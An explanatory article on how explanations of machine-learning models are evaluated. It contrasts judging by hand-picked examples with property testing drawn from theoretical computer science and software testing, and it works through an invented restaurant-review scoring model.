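# Property testing for explanations of machine-learning models, compared with evaluation by example

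## Explanation methods and the practice of judging them by example

Property testing is a way to find out whether explanations of machine-learning models are good. Before seeing any results, the evaluator names a quality that an explanation should have, such as accuracy about the model, and decides how to measure it, how to sample the cases, and what to compare the results against. Researchers have often instead proposed a new explanation method, printed a few explanations that look sensible, and relied on the reader to agree.

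A model here is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into a prediction. It might turn a photograph into the label "cat", or a restaurant review into a score. Large neural networks contain so many learned numbers that nobody can tell from them why an input produced its output. An explanation method takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour that people can read. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. The account may consist of rules, a decision tree, representative examples or plain text, but very often it is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) a number for its contribution to the output. For an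 image, the numbers are usually displayed over the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map.

A few explanation methods are common. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the predictions near that input. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes with each input feature. Anchors returns an if-then rule instead of numbers. As long as the features in the rule keep their values, the prediction nearly always stays the same. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024) found in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* that SHAP and LIME are the local methods applied researchers use most.

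An invented model scores restaurant reviews by adding up a number for each word. "Delicious" is worth 2, "fair" is worth 1, "somewhat" is worth -0.5, and every other word is worth 0. For the review "The food was delicious and the price somewhat fair", the model returns 2.5. Two explanation methods each assign attributions to "delicious", "fair" and "somewhat", in that order. Explanation A is (2, 1, -0.5), and explanation B is (1, 2, 0).

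A matches the model exactly. B swaps the two words of praise and misses the effect of "somewhat". But a reader who sees only the review and the explanations has no good reason to prefer A, because both pick out the words a person would. B may even look more natural, since "somewhat" reads like filler and many diners care about the price. A reader would need the model's own numbers to know that B is wrong, and people want explanations of real models because those models have no such simple list of numbers.

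### Why convincing examples settle so little

Anecdotal evaluation means judging an explanation method by a few selected examples that look convincing. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation in the field relied largely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They did not think this absurd, because explanations are for people, and one that strikes people as reasonable meets the first requirement, face validity. But face validity cannot rank two methods that both have it, such as A and B.

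An author with thousands of inputs prints four or five as examples. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that inspection by eye cannot keep up with the number of models, data samples and settings that a proper check would cover. Someone therefore has to choose the examples, and the choice may make the method look better than it is, even if the author doesn't mean to mislead. Outsiders are unlikely to detect this afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction ("with a higher income, you would have got the loan"). Even under strong assumptions about transparency, hand-picked counterfactual explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The paper proposes restricting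 in advance how people specify, generate and report explanations, much like fixing the cases of a test before running it.

Judging an explanation by example also depends on what the observer expects to see. A heatmap that highlights a cat's ears seems right because people recognise cats by their ears, and it would seem just as right if the model had ignored them. Leavitt and Morcos liken the exercise to a Rorschach test, and some heatmaps do look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. They had online workers practise chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, and another got empty ones, for instance that the move was the most advantageous, which the recommendation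 already implied. A third group got useful ones, such as that the pawn now forked king and rook. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and describe the work as still in progress, so this is early evidence, and it concerns readers more than any explanation method.

Honest selection and a neutral observer would still leave a difficulty, because the model and the explanation method can each fail separately. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, set out the four combinations:

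| Model | Explanation method | The explanation looks | Result of going by looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Sensible | Justified trust in both |
| Flawed | Flawed | Sensible, by accident | Trust in a flawed model |
| Sound | Flawed | Odd | Doubt about a sound model |
| Flawed | Sound | Odd | Doubt about a sound explanation method |

A reader who judges an explanation by whether it looks sensible reaches the right conclusion only when both the model and the explanation method are sound. Suppose the restaurant model had learned to add 2 for the word "price" because the glowing reviews in its training data happened to mention prices. A correct explanation would then give "price" a 2. This would look silly, and a reader might well reject the explanation method even though the fault was in the model. Dembinsky and colleagues worry most about the opposite error, in which a sensible-looking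 explanation strengthens trust in a bad model.

Their scheme is a little too simple. Under it, a flawed method applied to a sound model gives an odd explanation, but explanation B is a flawed account of a sound model and looks fine. A reader who sees an odd explanation also learns at least that something is broken, even if not what.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations have been judged on two different qualities, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness, also called "correctness" or "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility, or "coherence", is how well the explanation fits what people expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two and that most did not say which one they were evaluating.

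An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches similar text to a model's decisions. The text will sound right, but nothing ties it to how the model reached the decision. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and nothing warns the judge that it is unfaithful.

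They therefore exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality from any test of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also exclude comparison with explanations that people have marked as correct, because those record what the model *should* have done, and an explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes too. The argument seems right for ordinary models, but not for models built to behave in a set way, such as the restaurant model, because their builders know what the right explanation is.

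The distinction has become more pressing with language models, which produce fluent reasons for their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such a text can be coherent and persuasive but still miss the intermediate computations that led to the output. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a heatmap to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others, a condition that readers cannot verify by looking at the heatmap.

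### How common the practice has been

Nauta and colleagues made the best-known count of how papers evaluate explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. Of those 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Among the papers with user studies, 23% recruited domain experts, or about 5% of the 312.

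The 58% figure is less reassuring than it looks because 73 of the 181 papers behind it measured only one property, often plausibility. Measuring plausibility quantitatively still tests whether an explanation matches expectations, as judging it by eye does. Practice did improve over the period, as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

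These figures are now dated. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) covered 617 papers on explainability from two recent editions each of the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They found that 56% claimed to run experiments on faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. Nauta and colleagues' 58% included quantitative evaluation of any kind, so 56% for faithfulness alone suggests real progress. The newer figure needs some care, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded the papers, and its coding matched the researchers' on 88% of only 25 spot checks. It also recorded only what papers claimed, not whether the experiments were sound. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not count papers that rest on anecdotes alone, so their survey does not directly update the 33%.

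People who apply explanation methods evaluate their explanations less often than people who invent the methods. In Saarela and Podgorelec's review of 512 journal articles on applications, from January 2021 to February 2024, more than 58% did not evaluate their explanations. Another 20% relied on anecdotes, about 19% used some metric and about 8% asked domain experts. These figures do not show that practice got worse after 2020, because Nauta and colleagues counted papers that introduce methods. An author who uses SHAP to study groundwater may assume that somebody else has checked it. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), applied papers on detecting AI-made pictures still typically show a few heatmaps as illustration. The reader cannot tell whether such a map carries information about the picture or merely tends to highlight certain positions in the frame.

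In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) started from 18,254 papers and found human studies in 128, or 0.7%. They checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they missed studies that were described there in other words or not mentioned. The true share is probably much higher, but Suh and colleagues note that even if they had undercounted tenfold, it would be only 7%.

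### Uses of examples

Examples still have some value. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as essential and would choose an intuitive method over an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal, but they object to intuition that nobody has verified. They illustrate this with the bell curve. In one dimension, most of the probability lies near the centre, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the centre. The one-dimensional picture is a useful starting point, but it misleads anyone who extends it to higher dimensions without checking.

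They recommend turning the impression an example gives into a hypothesis that could prove false. The claim "Deleting 'fair' will lower the score by 2" can be tested and turns out to be false, whereas "Explanation B captures the model" is too vague to test. They also recommend that authors show where an example falls among all the others, compare it with a meaningful baseline, and grow more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels. Later work still uses this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that research which intervenes on a model's internal parts meets it more often than other approaches, though it still tends to lack stable units to intervene on and clear criteria for success.

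Examples can also expose gross faults. One counterexample refutes the claim that a method is always faithful, but confirming the claim would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers have relied too heavily on such refutations. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some input, and repeated refutations do little to help a user choose a method. They call instead for assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, which a single example, good or bad, cannot show.

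### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the alternatives to "you'll know it when you see it" by how much they involve people. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real work. For example, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the experimenter checks whether they do better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by other humans. These studies provide strong evidence but are expensive to run.

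Human-grounded evaluation still involves people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of people, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and a computer can apply it to thousands of cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the proxy.

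These kinds of evaluation measure different things, so they can't be ranked from weakest to strongest evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted and would make better decisions, so the system would do well in an application-grounded study, although its highlights misdescribe the model every time. Moshkovitz and colleagues worry about the opposite failure. They argue that researchers improve scores on functional metrics without checking whether the scores correspond to any benefit to users. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, 35.3% had used quantitative metrics to check that their explanations were correct, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an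 explanation's quality was a problem in their work.

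## Property testing in computer science and what carries over to explanations

An evaluator can rarely check an explanation method on every input a model might receive. Theoretical computer scientists had the same problem with functions too large to read in full, so they devised property testing, which checks a few randomly chosen inputs and supports a slightly weaker conclusion than a full check would. Programmers use a related, practical method in which a computer generates many inputs and searches for one that breaks a stated rule. Tests of explanations draw on both methods, but more on the second.

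### Testing a property with a few queries

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a list of a million bits contains only zeros. To be certain, they must read the whole list, since a single 1 could be anywhere. It is much easier to tell a list of zeros from one in which at least 5% of the bits are 1. A tester can read some bits at random and reject the list if any of them is a 1. Because the tester doesn't read every bit, a list with only three 1s will almost certainly pass. *Property Testing Tutorial* works through a toy problem of this kind.

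Rubinfeld and Sudan first formulated the general idea of property testing in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron widened it in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998). The distance between two functions is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. A function is "far" from a property if its distance from every function with that property is more than a chosen amount, e. If e is 5%, for example, a function is far from the property when more than 5% of its values would have to change to give it the property. A tester must accept functions that have the property and reject functions that are far from it, with a probability of error of at most d in each case. It may either accept or reject a function that lacks the property but is not far from it.

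Goldreich and colleagues also let the tester weight the distance by any probability distribution over the inputs, so that a disagreement on a common input counts for more than one on a rare input. A guarantee then holds only for the distribution from which the cases were drawn.

Some properties take far fewer queries to test than others. Goldreich and colleagues gave a tester for whether a network's points can be coloured with a fixed number of colours so that no two linked points match. The number of queries depends on e but not on the size of the network. When the tester rejects a network, it also returns a small piece that has no valid colouring, which proves that the whole network has none. For some other network properties, any tester has to inspect a fixed share of all pairs of points, so sampling saves little work.

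### The linearity test

Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, credits Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with pioneering the field. Their test checks whether a function is linear. In the simplest case the function f takes a string of bits and returns one bit. Adding two strings means adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings x and y. One run of the test has four steps:

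1. Pick two strings, x and y, independently and at random.
2. Add them to get x + y.
3. Look up f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
4. Accept if f(x) + f(y) equals f(x + y), and reject otherwise.

A linear function always passes. The function that returns 1 only for the two-bit string 11 can fail. With x = 10 and y = 01, both f(x) and f(y) are 0, but x + y is 11 and f(x + y) is 1, so the test rejects. This function differs from the constant function 0, which is linear, on one of the four inputs, and no linear function is closer, so its distance from linearity is 25%. Only 6 of the 16 possible pairs reveal the fault, so a single run usually misses it, but eight runs all miss it only about 2% of the time.

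MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on linearity testing (2016) explain that the test needs three lookups because some functions are far from linear yet agree with some linear function on any two inputs. The notes also prove that a function at distance e from linearity fails each run with probability at least the smaller of e/2 and 2/9. For functions on bits, Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, presents a stronger result: an e-far function fails on more than a fraction e of pairs, so 2/e runs catch it at least two-thirds of the time.

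Although each check uses only three values, a function that seldom fails the test must be close to a linear function. The proof in the MIT notes constructs a corrected version of f, called g. For a fixed string x, each string y gives an estimate of f(x), namely f(y) + f(x + y), and g(x) is the most common estimate. Wherever f and g differ, at least half of the estimates contradict f(x), so the test rejects at least half of the time when it picks that x. The overall rejection rate is therefore at least half the distance between f and g, so f is close to g if it seldom fails. If the rejection rate is below 2/9, more than two-thirds of the estimates agree at every x, which implies that g is exactly linear. The tester never has to identify g.

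The failure rate and the distance are still different quantities. In an example from the MIT notes, a function rounds each number from 0 to 8 to the nearest multiple of 3, with arithmetic that wraps round at 9. The function disagrees with every linear function on at least two-thirds of its inputs but fails the test on only 2/9 of pairs of inputs. Goldreich adds that in some number systems a function further from linear can fail less often than one that is closer. Without a theorem connecting the two quantities, a low failure rate on a check does not establish that a function nearly has the property.

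### Testing programs and models against rules

Software engineers usually want to find an input on which a program fails, so that they can fix the program. They seldom ask how far it is from correct. Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented QuickCheck, a tool that tests a rule the programmer expects to hold for all inputs. It generates random inputs, 100 by default, and either reports that they all passed or prints a counterexample. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck might return the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. Reversing the joined list gives [1, -2, 2], while the faulty rule gives [2, 1, -2]. Programmers have since written versions of QuickCheck for around 40 languages.

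Claessen and Hughes cite Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, but QuickCheck offers no bound on distance, and they call the figure of 100 test cases "rather arbitrary". They worry more about how the cases are distributed. In one trial, a function that inserts a number into an ordered list passed all 100 cases, but 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had a single element. That left 19 cases that could expose a bug affecting longer lists. They warn that a programmer who never looks at the distribution may gain a false sense of security from many inadequate tests.

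With machine-learning models, there is often no record of the right output for an input. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for one by stating how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, drew on it for CheckList, a method for testing language models. CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, which a template can produce in large numbers.
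- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and expects the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect should go one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried these tests on the commercial sentiment models of the time. Google's model failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations, and its score rose by more than the allowed margin on 34.6% of tweets after an insult was added. Models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Two research models also failed simple negation tests. Their average scores on the sentences with negation in a standard dataset, 91.5% and 93.9%, had hidden this fault, much as a few good examples can.

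They also gave 18 people, in three groups of six, two hours to test a model. Those without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs each on average. Those with a list of capabilities to test, such as handling negation and the order of events, found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list of capabilities.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The commercial models correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. Invariance tests also assume that the change is irrelevant, so *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) checks that the altered text keeps its meaning. The paper examines whether altering the words with high attributions exposes more failures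 than unguided changes.

Random cases can easily miss a rare fault. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) searches for violations instead. The user writes an assumption about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. For fairness, the assumption might be that two applicants differ only in sex, and the assertion that the model treats them alike. MLCheck trains a decision tree or neural network to imitate the model, and a logic solver looks for a violation in the imitation. MLCheck then tries the same inputs on the real model. If the real model satisfies the assertion, MLCheck uses the mismatch to improve the imitation and searches again. It found violations in some hard cases where other tools found none. But when it finds nothing, it gives no estimate of how common violations are, because the solver does not draw its cases at random.

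### How many random cases reveal a fault

Suppose a rule fails on a fraction e of inputs and an evaluator draws n inputs independently at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so all n miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is at most d whenever

n ≥ ln(1/d) / e.

*Sublinear Time Algorithms*, a set of course slides, presents this as the Witness Lemma, where a witness is a case that exposes the violation. To keep the chance of missing a fault on 5% of inputs to 5%, an evaluator needs about ln(20)/0.05, or 60, random cases. If all 60 pass, the evaluator can rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, meaning that a method with such a rate would pass all 60 less than 5% of the time. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Rarer faults need more cases, about 300 for a fault on 1% of inputs. QuickCheck's default of 100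 cases would miss such a fault 37% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a few examples establish little. An explanation method that fails on 30% of inputs has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of passing three random examples. Hand-picked examples provide no such guarantee. If a method fails on 70% of inputs, an author who checks ten random explanations will find at least three good ones to print 62% of the time, whereas three random examples would all look good less than 3% of the time.

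The calculation assumes that the evaluator can recognise a violation in each case, which is easy for a reversed list but often difficult for an explanation.

### The parts of a property test for explanations

Before running a property test, the evaluator fixes the property, a metric that turns it into a number, a rule for drawing cases, and a threshold or other standard of comparison.

| Part | Linearity test | Property test for explanations | Anecdotal evaluation |
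|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Linearity | A named quality, such as faithfulness | Often unstated |
| Metric | Whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) | A formula or procedure, the same for every case | The reader's impression |
| Cases | Random pairs of inputs | A random draw from a stated set of inputs | The author's selection |
| Standard | Reject at the first violation | A threshold, or a baseline such as random attributions | None |
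| What a good result supports | Closeness to a linear function | A score or violation rate for that set of inputs | That some good examples exist |

For the restaurant model, the property might be faithfulness. The metric could count a violation whenever the fall in the score from deleting a single word differs from that word's attribution by more than 0.1. The cases could be 60 reviews drawn at random from the past year, and the threshold could be no violations. Explanation A passes on the review about the delicious food. Explanation B fails because it gives "fair" a 2, and deleting the word lowers the score by only 1. The evaluator can discover this from the model's outputs, without seeing its list of word values. This metric suits a model that only adds up word values. If words interacted, deleting them one at a time could make a correct explanation look wrong.

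Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, ran tests of this kind on SHAP and LIME, using models that predict house prices and wine quality. Under one of their rules, changing the feature with the largest attribution should move the prediction more than an equal change to the feature with the smallest. On house prices, both methods broke the rule for 6% of inputs. On wine, SHAP broke it for 26% and LIME for 20%. At that rate, SHAP would satisfy the rule on all of three randomly chosen wine examples about 41% of the time.

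A stricter rule requires the ratio between the top two attributions to match the ratio between those features' effects on the prediction. Violation rates ranged from 33% to 70%, so an attribution could rank features correctly and still misstate how much they mattered. Spieker and colleagues also compared SHAP and LIME with random attributions. The correlation between the ranking of features by attribution and by actual effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, and about 0.3 for both on wine. Random attributions scored about 0, so both methods carried information about the models, though much less on wine.

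### Where the analogy breaks down

Beckh, Müller and Rüping (2022), in *A Quantitative Human-Grounded Evaluation Process for Explainable Machine Learning*, write that their process, which checks an explanation against the model before checking it with users, "follows the idea of property testing". But they define no distance, prove no bound on the number of cases and cite none of the theoretical work. They base their proposed test scenarios for checking plausibility on software testing, citing CheckList. In one scenario, uninformative words such as "the" should not be part of an explanation. In another, replacing adjectives with synonyms should not change the attribution.

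Most explanation metrics also return a score, with no guarantee about accepting or rejecting anything. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that their tests lack the clear pass or fail of ordinary software testing, and say they are also interested in the size of the differences. A score helps somebody choose between SHAP and LIME. But to decide whether a correlation of 0.63 makes SHAP good enough for a particular purpose, somebody still has to choose a threshold and defend it.

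Evaluators seldom define "far" either. A natural definition is the share of inputs on which the explanation would have to change for the method to have the property. This works well for some properties. To test whether a method gives the same explanation twice, an evaluator can run it twice on each of 60 random inputs. Any difference is a violation, and the 60-case calculation applies directly. For faithfulness, the evaluator must first decide how inaccurate a single explanation can be before it counts as a violation. The metric may also be only loosely related to faithfulness, just as the rounding function's failure rate understates its distance from linearity. A theorem relates the failure rate in Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test to the distance from linearity. Most explanation metrics have nothing comparable, although researchers have proved sample bounds for a few precisely defined properties.

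The most serious difference is that the true explanation is usually unknown. A linearity tester can look up every value it needs, because the rule concerns only the function's own values. An evaluator can look up a model's outputs but normally has no correct explanation to compare with the one being tested. Lee and Wong (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this problem by building models with known inner workings, much as programmers write small tests for one behaviour at a time. Metamorphic rules work on ordinary models, but their failures are harder to interpret. Spieker and colleagues found that on average 26% to 33% of the features an explanation method treated as irrelevant still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. They point out that the method is not necessarily wrong, since every feature might matter somewhat, or a low-ranked feature might matter only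 in combination with others.

Beckh and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scenarios. If "the" turns up in an explanation, the model may really be relying on "the". A violation can therefore point to a fault in the model, in the explanation method or in the rule itself. Bad rules are common even in ordinary programming, where people can usually write down what a correct program should do. Claessen and Hughes found that the errors they uncovered were split roughly equally among the programs, the rules and the code that generated the test cases.

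## Choosing the properties and ordering the checks

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness and still be useless, for instance if it lists correct attributions for five hundred words. It can also be wrong even though it is short and clear. An evaluator therefore needs to test several properties and decide which ones matter and which to test first. Beckh and colleagues proposed that engineers first check the explanation against the model and then with users, and repeat the checks against the model whenever they change the explanation to suit the users.

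### Nine properties in two groups

Beckh and colleagues list nine properties and sort them by whether the reader makes a difference. Six are user-independent properties, which concern only the explanation and the model:

- Faithfulness is the quality that explanation A of the restaurant review (2 for "delicious", 1 for "fair", -0.5 for "somewhat") has and explanation B (1, 2, 0) lacks.
- Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. An explanation that mentions only "delicious" is true as far as it goes, but two other words also affected the score.
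- Repeatability, which they call "consistency", means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and so do two models that compute the same function.
- Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Changing "food" to "meal" should not reshuffle the attributions.
- Contrastivity means that the explanation answers "why not?" or "what if?", for example why the review scored 2.5 and not 4.
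- Confidence means that the explanation includes information about probability, such as how sure the model was.

The three user-dependent properties are compactness (the size of the explanation), plausibility, and usability (how far the explanation satisfies users and helps them do their task). Beckh and colleagues call the first group "trustworthiness" and the second "comprehensibility".

Some of the sorting is debatable. Beckh and colleagues put compactness in the second group, even though a computer can count the words in an explanation without consulting anybody. Their reason is that people can hold only a few "chunks" in mind at once, and an expert may take in as one chunk what a beginner reads as five. Confidence fits the first group less well, because an explanation can display a probability and still misdescribe the model completely.

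### The order of the checks

The process has five steps:

1. Engineers interview users about what they want to accomplish and which questions they need answered. Design guidelines for comparable systems can fill in the rest.
2. They turn the answers into a catalogue of requirements.
3. They choose explanation methods that meet the requirements and build the system.
4. They run the user-independent checks. If the explanations misrepresent the model, they go back to step 3 and choose another method.
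5. They run the user-dependent checks, either in a study with real users or with quantitative measures. If users can't understand the explanations, the engineers go back to step 2 and revise the catalogue. Once they have changed the system, they repeat step 4.

Not every check applies to every method. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, are less repeatable than deterministic ones, so Beckh and colleagues suggest keeping a fact sheet for each method that lists which properties apply to it. But an evaluator who drops a check because a method is bound to fail it is close to choosing the test after seeing the result.

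The faithfulness check comes before the checks that depend on users, partly because a wrong explanation defeats what people want explanations for, such as learning science from a model or verifying that it meets a legal requirement. If users saw the explanations first, they might also prefer B, and the engineers would then improve a system that misdescribes the model.

The order also affects what a plausibility check can show. If an explanation looks odd but has already passed the faithfulness checks, the oddity most likely comes from the model. For example, users who object to a faithful explanation that gives "price" a 2 have found a fault in the model. Beckh and colleagues conclude that checking the plausibility of a trustworthy explanation gives information only about the model.

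Their own process doesn't fully reflect this, because a failed check sends the engineers back to the choice of method or to the catalogue of requirements, but never to the model. Engineers who followed the steps literally might replace a faithful method because it had exposed a fault in the model. Beckh and colleagues do warn against blaming the explanation method when the model is behaving unexpectedly, so the missing step looks like an oversight.

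*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds a practical reason for a similar order. Computers can check many properties cheaply, so engineers can discard unpromising methods before paying for studies with people.

The order has drawbacks too. Engineers can't say that a method has passed step 4 without a pass mark, and Beckh and colleagues don't give one. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a clear threshold. They recommend comparing scores with those of naive or random explanations, but beating a random explanation is a weak standard. Step 4 would also reject the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong and so helps users without describing the model. Rejecting it would be right in a legal dispute, but less obviously right if the only aim is to help users make better decisions.

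### Shorter explanations and the second round of checks

Beckh and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two groups with the sentence "The food was delicious and the price somewhat fair". A user asks for a more compact explanation, and the engineer stops highlighting "fair". The explanation is now more compact but less complete. The invented restaurant model, which scores this review 2.5, makes it possible to measure the loss:

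| Words shown | Sum of their attributions | Gap from the score of 2.5 | Size of the attributions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious, fair, somewhat | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| delicious, fair | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| delicious, somewhat | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| delicious | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Dropping "fair" is a poor way to shorten the explanation, since dropping "somewhat" saves as much space and loses half as much attribution. The engineer would find this out by repeating the completeness check. The original explanation passed the faithfulness test from the previous section, but the shorter version the user asked for fails it if a missing word counts as an attribution of 0, because deleting "fair" from the review still lowers the score by 1.

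The bottom row shows why the choice of metric matters. The explanation with only "delicious" leaves out the most, but its gap from the score is no larger than that of "delicious, fair", because the effects of "fair" and "somewhat" partly cancel. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would think that "fair" added nothing.

Engineers might try to avoid the conflict by letting users decide. In another example from Beckh and colleagues, the engineer adds a slider that sets how many chunks the explanation displays. Users can then stop at whichever setting looks most plausible to them, and so confirm what they already believed about the model, even though all the information seems to remain available. Suppose the restaurant model had learned to add 1.5 for "price". With the slider at one word, the explanation shows only "delicious". A manager who assumes that the model judges the food will be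 satisfied with that and won't move the slider to two words, which would reveal the fault.

Beckh and colleagues suggest, as a possible remedy, telling users how their adjustments affect trustworthiness. They think the demands of trustworthiness may be non-negotiable when someone is certifying a model or using explanations in a legal dispute. They also worry that compromises on faithfulness could allow manipulation when the people providing an explanation and those relying on it have opposing interests. They leave open whether such a trade-off is ever justifiable.

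A partial answer is to test every version that a user might see. Nauta and colleagues cite a proposal by Gilpin and colleagues to judge explanation methods along the curve from the most interpretable explanation to the most complete. For the slider, this would mean running the user-independent checks at each setting and perhaps removing the settings that fail.

### Other conflicts between properties

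An explanation can easily do well on one property by giving up the others. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights an entire image. The heatmap includes every relevant region, but it is hardly compact and probably not correct. An explanation that names the same concept for every input would be perfectly repeatable, continuous and compact, but it would reveal almost nothing about the model.

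Subhash and colleagues reviewed the conflicts that researchers had reported and concluded that no single explanation will have every property. Faithfulness and compactness don't always conflict. A model that is simple enough to read is its own explanation, and it has both. The conflict starts when the model is too complicated to show in full. LIME handles this by choosing the explanation E that minimises

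error(E) + λ × complexity(E),

where the error measures how badly E imitates the model near the input, and the complexity might be the number of features E uses. The number λ sets how much accuracy the method will give up to save a feature. Whoever chooses λ is deciding how to trade faithfulness against compactness, whether or not they think of it that way.

Faithfulness can also conflict with continuity. Suppose a model treats "fair" as praise but "only fair" as a complaint. The two inputs are nearly the same, but a faithful explanation has to change sharply between them. Some methods make explanations steadier by averaging them over nearby inputs. Subhash and colleagues cite one study in which this drastically reduced faithfulness, and another that proved it increases faithfulness under certain assumptions. An engineer who averages explanations this way therefore needs to test their faithfulness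 again.

Homogeneity, a less familiar property, means that explanations are equally good for different groups of inputs, such as loan applications from men and from women. Suppose the average error of the explanations is 0.1 for one group and 0.5 for another group of the same size. One metric subtracts the overall average error from the worst-served group's error, which gives 0.2. Another takes the difference between the two groups' errors, which gives 0.4. Making explanations equally faithful for all groups can lower their faithfulness overall. Subhash and colleagues report that Balagopalan and colleagues suggest maximising faithfulness for the worst-served group instead.

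User-dependent properties are also linked to one another. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 85 relations between properties in 34 papers. Most of these relations were between users' subjective judgements of a system and their experience of using it.

### Other lists of properties

Beckh and colleagues presented the process at a workshop in the spring of 2022 and published it as a position paper at a German conference that autumn. The paper contains no experiment, so there is no evidence that their order produces better explanations than, for example, starting with a user study. They also left to future research whether users would place appropriate trust in systems built this way.

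It is unclear whether anyone has since used the whole process. Later work has divided evaluation in similar ways, though it did not necessarily build on this process. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that the mechanisms that generate explanations need separate, mainly algorithmic validation. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) separates properties that require studies with people from those that a formula can measure, and applies its framework to LIME and SHAP.

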